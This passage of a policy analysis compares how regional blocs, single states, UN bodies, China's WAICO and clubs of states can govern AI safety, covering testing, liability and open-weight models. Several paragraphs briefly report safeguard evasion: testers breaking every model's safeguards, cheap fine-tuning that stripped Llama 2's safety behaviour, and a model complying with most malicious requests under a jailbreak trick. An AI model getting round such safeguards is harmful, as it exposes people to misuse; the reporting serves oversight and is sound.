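Countries may not need a common text if their different rules achieve the same thing. Turobov and colleagues collected 327 documents and press releases on AI published between 2015 and 2024: 72 from APEC (the Asia-Pacific economic forum), 85 from ASEAN, 99 from the AU and 71 from the G20. They used a language model to sort the texts into themes, then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand. They also drew a network showing which organisations shared which themes, counting a theme only if an organisation mentioned it at least eight times.

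All four organisations share ten priorities, including education, work, climate and gender equality, but pursue them with different tools, which Turobov and colleagues call "functional equivalence". To reduce bias, APEC favours trial schemes in which companies test systems under a regulator's supervision, while ASEAN asks companies that deploy AI to build in safeguards. The AU stresses closing the social gaps that AI might widen, and the G20 wants more varied training data. The researchers therefore advise negotiators to agree on the protection they want and have each side show how its own rules provide it, instead of asking a partner to copy a law such as the GDPR.

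This is good advice for a negotiator, but the evidence behind it is limited. The study covers what organisations write, not what companies do, so it can show that two tools share an aim but not that they work equally well. Its notion of equivalence is also very loose in places. APEC wants data to flow across borders, while the AU wants states to control it. Turobov and colleagues accept that no single framework could combine the two, yet count them as equivalent because each suits its members' circumstances, though a company that has to move data between the two regions would see a conflict.

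The ten shared priorities do not include testing or incident reporting, an omission that matters for AI safety. AI risk is among the 15 most frequent themes for the AU and the G20, but not for ASEAN or APEC.

Schwab and colleagues examined what rules on general-purpose AI require in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. They coded each provision as it stood on 30 July 2026. The provisions fall into four areas: systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and serious incident reporting. They also recorded where a jurisdiction had no rule.

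| What the jurisdictions have | Result |
|---|---|
| Provisions in at least three of the four areas | 16 of 20 |
| At least one provision in all four areas | 11 of 20 |
| More than one provision in every area | 5 of 20 |
| Share of all provisions that are in binding law | 22% |
| Binding duty on a model's developer to evaluate it | Only the EU |

The twenty are therefore much more alike in the subjects they cover than in the force of their rules. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models can act on what they find. This weakens the case for functional equivalence in safety, because a voluntary test protects as well as a compulsory one only if the developer cooperates. Like the Cambridge study, the mapping covers texts, not enforcement, and some binding rules may go unenforced.

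Asian governments in particular have taken different approaches, from binding laws in South Korea and Vietnam to voluntary rules in Singapore. ASEAN would struggle to present a regional model to others while its members disagree on whether AI rules should be law.

### Overlapping bodies

Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" in 2004 for a set of overlapping institutions that deal with one subject and have no hierarchy among them. They were writing about plant genes, which come under separate agreements on farming, patents and biodiversity. AI now has a regime complex. France, for example, belongs to the EU, the Council of Europe, the OECD, the G7 and the network of AI institutes, and takes part in United Nations talks on AI. No one has the authority to settle conflicts among these bodies.

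In a regime complex, governments can take a dispute or proposal to the body that suits them best, a practice known as forum shopping. In 1996 the United States challenged Canada's protection of its magazines at the World Trade Organization instead of under the North American trade agreement, which exempted culture, and it won. African governments similarly moved tax negotiations from the OECD to the United Nations.

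Scholars disagree about who gains from fragmented governance. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in 2007 that it favours powerful states, which can create new forums when the old ones become inconvenient and can afford experts for all of them. Robert Keohane and David Victor were more hopeful in a 2011 paper on climate change, which argued that a loose set of institutions can adapt better than a single comprehensive treaty, especially when governments' interests diverge. Both arguments apply to AI. A government that dislikes binding rules can put its effort into voluntary principles and still say it supports international cooperation. But the network of institutes could publish a testing method while the Council of Europe was still waiting for ratifications, and a single organisation might have delayed both the method and the treaty.

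### Regional deals and global ones

Trade economists have argued for decades about whether regional agreements help or hinder global ones. Jacob Viner showed in 1950 that a regional deal can make its own members poorer. Suppose a country buys a machine from the cheapest foreign supplier for $100 and charges a 20% tariff, so the buyer pays $120. The country then removes the tariff for a neighbour whose machine costs $110. The buyer switches and saves $10, but the government loses $20 in tariff revenue, so the country is $10 worse off.

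Jagdish Bhagwati later asked whether such deals were "building blocks" or "stumbling blocks" to global free trade. The evidence is mixed. Nuno Limão found that, in global talks, the United States cut tariffs less on goods that it already imported under preferential deals. Antoni Estevadeordal, Caroline Freund and Emanuel Ornelas found the opposite in Latin America, where countries that lowered tariffs for their neighbours tended to lower them for everyone else afterwards.

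Recognition agreements for AI tests could hold back wider cooperation in the way Bhagwati feared. If the EU accepted tests only from American and Singaporean laboratories, a company might pay one of them for a Swahili evaluation that a laboratory in Nairobi could do better for less. The approved laboratories would then have a reason to oppose recognizing others.

Safety rules for the model itself are less likely to exclude anyone, because they protect its users everywhere. But governments outside the bloc have less reason to sign a global agreement, because they already get much of the benefit without paying for a regulator. A successful bloc could therefore weaken demand for such an agreement even if it excludes no one.

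Supporters of regional action can reply that partial coordination now is worth more than full coordination later. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI accidents and misuse cost the world $100 billion a year. Regional schemes could prevent 20% of this starting today. A global agreement would prevent 80%, but could not start for seven years and has a 50% chance of happening. Over ten years, waiting for the global agreement would save $120 billion on average. The regional schemes would save $200 billion, even if they ruled out a global agreement.

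Other assumptions can reverse the result. If a global agreement were certain and only three years away, waiting would save $560 billion, and a regional scheme that prevented the agreement would be a serious mistake. If regional schemes prevented only 10% of the harm, they would save $100 billion on their own, and would be better than waiting only if the global agreement still had at least about a one-in-ten chance of happening.

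Meaningful global coordination seems likely to take a long time. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House analysis in which Wilkinson and others argue that it will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. If they are right, a regional incident register or a shared testing method would be useful preparation even if it prevented little harm at first, because governments would not have to invent one during the crisis.

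The 20% figure is the doubtful one. Regional cooperation might plausibly achieve it against deepfakes or fraud, where national police and regulators can act on shared warnings, but is much less likely to against dangers that arise while a developer is training or testing a frontier model. The EU has some influence there through its market, but the other blocs' voluntary texts probably have almost none. For those dangers, the network of AI institutes may be the more valuable form of partial coordination because its members, though only ten, include the United States.

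## What single states and global bodies can do that blocs cannot

The network of AI institutes can make progress without China, because a good test method helps everyone once it is written. An agreement not to release dangerous models depends much more on full participation, because one capable developer outside it can undo everyone else's efforts. The economist Scott Barrett explained this difference in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a book about global public goods, which are benefits that reach every country whether or not it helped produce them.

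For some of these goods, only the best single effort counts. If one space agency deflects an asteroid, every country is safe and a second deflection adds nothing. For others, the efforts add up. A tonne of carbon emissions cut in Chile counts as much as a tonne cut in Poland. Some goods depend on whoever does least. Smallpox ended only after health workers stopped it in 1977 in Somalia, the last country with natural cases. If they had failed, it could have spread back to other countries.

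Some AI safety work only needs to be done once. Britain's AI Security Institute released its testing software, Inspect, for free in 2024, and the eleven ASEAN governments would gain little by each writing their own. Other work is cumulative, such as incident reports and tests in neglected languages, so a bloc can help by contributing some. Blocs are in their weakest position when it comes to keeping dangerous models from escaping or reaching the public, because that depends on the least careful developer.

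### Five developers

If five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If a bloc gets two of them to cut their risk to 0.1%, the total falls only to 3.2%. Even if those two became perfectly safe, it would still be 3.0%.

| Developers that cut their risk to 0.1% | Chance of a disaster in one year | Chance in ten years |
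|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| Two | 3.2% | 27.5% |
| Three | 2.3% | 20.6% |
| All five | 0.5% | 4.9% |

If all five developers take part, ten years carry as much risk as one year did before. The bloc's partial success could also disappear if the other three developers took advantage of their rivals' caution by cutting corners. If their own risk rose to 1.6%, the total would return to its original level.

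The figures are invented and probably understate the EU's influence. EU rules cover any developer that sells there, so the EU may influence all five developers, at least for models they release. The figures are about right for ASEAN or the African Union (AU), whose rules bind none of the five.

AI safety is also harder to coordinate than smallpox eradication was. Rich countries could pay for vaccines in the poor countries where eradication was most likely to fail, and they gained from doing so. The least careful AI developer is likely to be a well-funded company in a powerful state, and only that state can order it to stop.

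### What Washington and Beijing can order

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the American president demand information from companies for national defence. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the act to make developers report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No bloc could have imposed or dropped such a duty on American companies so quickly.

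Since then Washington has mostly relied on promises. In September 2026 Trump brought together top executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Congress has been more ambitious on paper. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counts dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. Three of the main proposals show how the debate moved during the year:

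- In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, discussed in July, could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI.
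- In September Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, and a power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The Senate draft would give Washington more direct control over frontier developers than the EU has, because Washington could block a model in the US before anyone used it. But any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, because a new Congress begins that day.

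In the United States, the binding rules so far come from the states. California's law covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all headquartered there, so one American state has direct jurisdiction over more leading developers than any of the four blocs. New York passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027, that gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and a federal law could override them. If Congress replaced them with something weaker, the EU's rules would matter more than they do now.

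China's government already decides which chatbots companies may offer to the Chinese public. Under its Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The assessment mostly covers illegal and politically sensitive content, and the measures do not apply to models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. But the government would not need a new institution to add tests of whether a model helps users with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

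### Testing before release

National institutes have done most of the independent testing of AI models before release. In December 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1. It solved 45% of 40 cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model tested. By the end of 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 models. Its testers had broken the safeguards of every model they attacked, though this was getting harder. An expert needed ten minutes to find a general way around one model's biological safeguards, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

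Britain has no law that compels developers to hand over their models, so its AI Security Institute depends on their goodwill for access. It still got access to Anthropic's Mythos before the EU did. In April 2026 the institute reported that the model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. A month later, the European Commission was still pressing for access. Technical staff whom developers respect seem to have mattered more than the size of the EU's market, at least until the Commission's legal powers began in August.

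Some AI safety tests require knowledge that only certain states have. For example, a tester has to know how to build a nuclear weapon to check whether a model reveals how to do it. The US Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency has tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting since 2024, and the two later built a filter that separated worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early trials. France could do similar work within the EU, but it would be very unlikely to share the test questions with the 26 other governments. ASEAN, the AU and the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) have no member with the necessary knowledge.

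### How fast national laws passed

| Law | First draft or bill | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures on generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| Japan's AI promotion law | February 2025 | September 2025 | 7 |
| California's frontier AI law | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | 40 |
| Canada's AI bill | June 2022 | Never, lapsed in January 2025 | None |

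The national and state governments in this table that passed laws all did so much faster than the EU, which took 40 months, or 64 if counted until the Commission could fine a model developer. But the laws are not equally ambitious. Japan's has no penalties, and California's covers only frontier models, whereas the AI Act also regulates recruitment software and medical devices. Canada and the US Congress show that a single government can also spend years on legislation without passing it. The EU legislated for 27 countries at once in its 40 months, and ASEAN, which would need eleven national laws, would probably take longer.

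### The United Nations

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report by a programme of the China-based World Internet Conference, makes the usual argument that global action is needed because neither national nor regional measures can contain risks that cross borders. It cites figures from an OECD monitor in which recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Much of the rise may reflect more press coverage, but the argument about borders still holds. The report proposes putting the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance.

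The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings all member states together once a year, and each meeting ends with a summary by the co-chairs. It first met in July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who write an annual report on risks and effects that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, concludes that neither body can produce binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty.

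At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The framework could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

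Participants at the summit also proposed shared regional pools of AI processors, so that poorer countries could count on a basic level of computing power. A region could run such a pool without the consent of Washington or Beijing, but would still need a supplier willing to sell it the chips.

The day after the Barbados summit, Guterres told the UN Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Security Council is the one global body that could make such measures compulsory. In 2004 it ordered every state to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups, and it could require similar laws for stolen AI models. The United States and China can each veto its resolutions,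 so the Council could bind the 191 other countries to rules that those two accept, but could not bind either of them without its consent.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has started its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing it in Shanghai, among them Russia, Brazil, ten African states and twelve Asian ones (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*), which needs only three ratifications to take effect.

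WAICO's Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 of those could pass a decision that the other eight opposed. With three members, two could meet and decide, and Magliveras worries that WAICO could start as little more than a bilateral arrangement.

Its functions mostly concern access to AI, through training, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encouraging open-source work. It is also meant to align members' rules and technical standards. Magliveras thinks the Council might one day adopt binding principles without a new treaty, but the functions in the agreement do not include testing models, carrying out inspections or imposing penalties. It covers only civilian AI.

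*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares the plan for WAICO with 14 other AI initiatives. The paper scores each initiative's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracts its emphasis on rights and safety. The EU AI Act scored −2, ASEAN's guide 0, the AU's strategy +1.5 and WAICO +2. The cases are few, and the scores measure what founding documents emphasise, so they are weak evidence of later behaviour. But the closeness of the AU and WAICO scores suggests that WAICO would appeal to African governments, and its membership supports this.

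*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists WAICO's first 37 members. They include 13 AU states and seven of ASEAN's eleven, but only Oman from the GCC and no EU states. Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines are not on the list. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of AI institutes. If WAICO writes technical standards, a common ASEAN standard will be harder to agree on, because seven members will already have one. WAICO's Council can give observer status to other organisations, which would at least let ASEAN and the AU follow its work.

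### An agency with inspectors

Proposals for a stronger global body usually take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems, require audits and restrict their use. A UN advisory body considered an AI agency in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, but did not recommend creating one at that stage.

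Such an agency could decide only what states allowed it to. IAEA inspectors work in a country because its government agrees to admit them, and North Korea expelled them in 2002. For AI, the most important agreements would be with the United States and China.

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a global organisation that would certify governments instead of companies, checking that each country's regulator meets a minimum standard. To add pressure, members would refuse AI products from uncertified countries and could refuse to sell them chips. The plan resembles civil aviation, where a UN agency audits national regulators and other countries may bar airlines from a country with poor oversight. The EU, which already supervises model developers itself, could apply for certification as one jurisdiction. Its threat to stop importing would also carry more weight than any single member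 state's.

### Deals between two powers, and clubs

The United States and China could do the most together, because they have jurisdiction over nearly every frontier developer. Their agreement comes closest to the last row in the table of five developers. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that "joint guardrails" were needed, while the Chinese account stressed keeping AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither side gave details. A channel for incidents is worth having because it could stop one side from mistaking an escaped model for a deliberate attack, but it does not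 make any developer safer.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

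Canada wants a permanent body called a Technology Stability Board. In September its AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing the idea with other G7 members (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). On 3 December he said that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired from 2011 to 2018. The Financial Stability Board has no treaty and cannot punish anyone, but each year it lists the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. A similar list of AI developers would be useful if home governments imposed extra duties on the companies named.

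The EU is also trying again for a global pact. It hopes that the November elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, will make a deal easier, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, is raising the pact in the G7, the G20 and the UN. The hope may be premature, because the president negotiates international agreements, a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and Trump can veto ordinary laws until January 2029. The EU could more realistically hope for an American law with duties close to those in its own law, which would have much the same effect on American developers.

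| Grouping | Members | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Nothing binding |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | The content of its own reports |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five with a veto | Rules that bind every state |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | Its programmes and shared standards |
| US–China dialogue | Two | Whatever the two agree to impose at home |
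| Paris Call | Six states and ten companies | Nothing beyond the signatories' promises |
| Technology Stability Board | Proposed | Not yet settled |

Clubs of like-minded states can reach an agreement faster than regional blocs because they can leave out governments that object. But this selectivity means they attract the countries and companies that would have behaved well anyway, and a member that changes its mind can ignore its promise. A bloc contains governments that did not choose one another. France and Germany opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in 2023, and the rules now apply in both countries. The EU's rules are stronger than those the clubs have produced, though its courts and single market explain this better than geography does. ASEAN's members are neighbours too, and their guide is no more binding on developers than the Paris Call.

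A club could also form among the states that supply a key technology, as happened with nuclear exports. The founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 1970s included the United States and the Soviet Union, which were neither neighbours nor like-minded, but all the founders sold what a bomb-maker would need. The AI equivalents are the few places that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. In 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted exports of some of these machines to China after American pressure. The Netherlands acted under its own licensing powers, so one member largely controls the EU's most important asset in the AI supply chain.

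### Models that anyone can download

Every arrangement described so far assumes that someone can still control a model after its release. That assumption fails when a developer publishes the weights. In February 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but the model spread anyway.

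A developer's home government can prevent it from publishing a model's weights but cannot recall the copies afterward, and neither would a bloc's fine or an international inspection. For example, Italy's data protection authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the weights or use the model through another company's servers.

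Safeguards are easy to remove once a model's weights are published. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on extra training and removed most of the safety behaviour from a version of Meta's Llama 2. Open-weight models also limit what regulators can achieve by regulating closed ones. If the best open models trail the best closed models by eight months, a rule that stops closed models from helping with cyberattacks delays public access to that ability by about eight months. After that, the rule protects people only if the developers of open models follow it too.

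Hardware requirements put some limits on the misuse of open models. A model with a trillion parameters takes up roughly a terabyte of memory and needs a server with about eight expensive chips, so many users rent access from a cloud company that a regulator can reach. Smaller, less capable models run on a laptop. Publication also helps weak regulators in one respect, because they can test an open model without anyone's permission. In September 2025 the American institute tested DeepSeek's models and found that one of them complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. An African or Southeast Asian institute could run the same kind of test on a modest budget.

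### What a bloc still controls at home

Defenders of regional action can reply that most people will never run a model themselves. They will encounter models in banks, clinics and government offices, and a bloc can regulate all of these. When a European company builds a downloaded model into a medical device, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply to that company, wherever the weights came from.

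Liability works in the same way. A revised EU law on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured customer can claim compensation from the company that sold the product without proving negligence. If that company used a free model from a developer in China, the customer does not have to pursue the developer. Companies and their insurers therefore have a reason to avoid models that nobody has tested properly. That incentive could do more for everyday safety than a fine on a distant developer.

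Governments are also large customers. Public authorities in the EU spend about 14% of GDP, or around $2.8 trillion a year, on goods and services. Only a small part of that goes to AI, but a developer that wants ministries, hospitals and schools as customers has to meet their conditions. Blocs with weak legal powers can use government purchasing too, because a government can set conditions for its own purchases without passing an AI law. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from official devices within days of each other in February 2025. ASEAN or the AU could keep a common list of models that had passed agreed tests and let each government decide whether to buy from it. The Gulf states, which already buy medicines through joint tenders, could go further and write safety tests into a joint tender for AI.

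These powers cover accidents and careless use inside the bloc. They do little to stop a criminal group that runs a downloaded model on servers abroad, because the group has no European customers to lose and no insurer to satisfy. Against such a group, a bloc can only help its members fix software flaws faster and warn one another when an attack begins.
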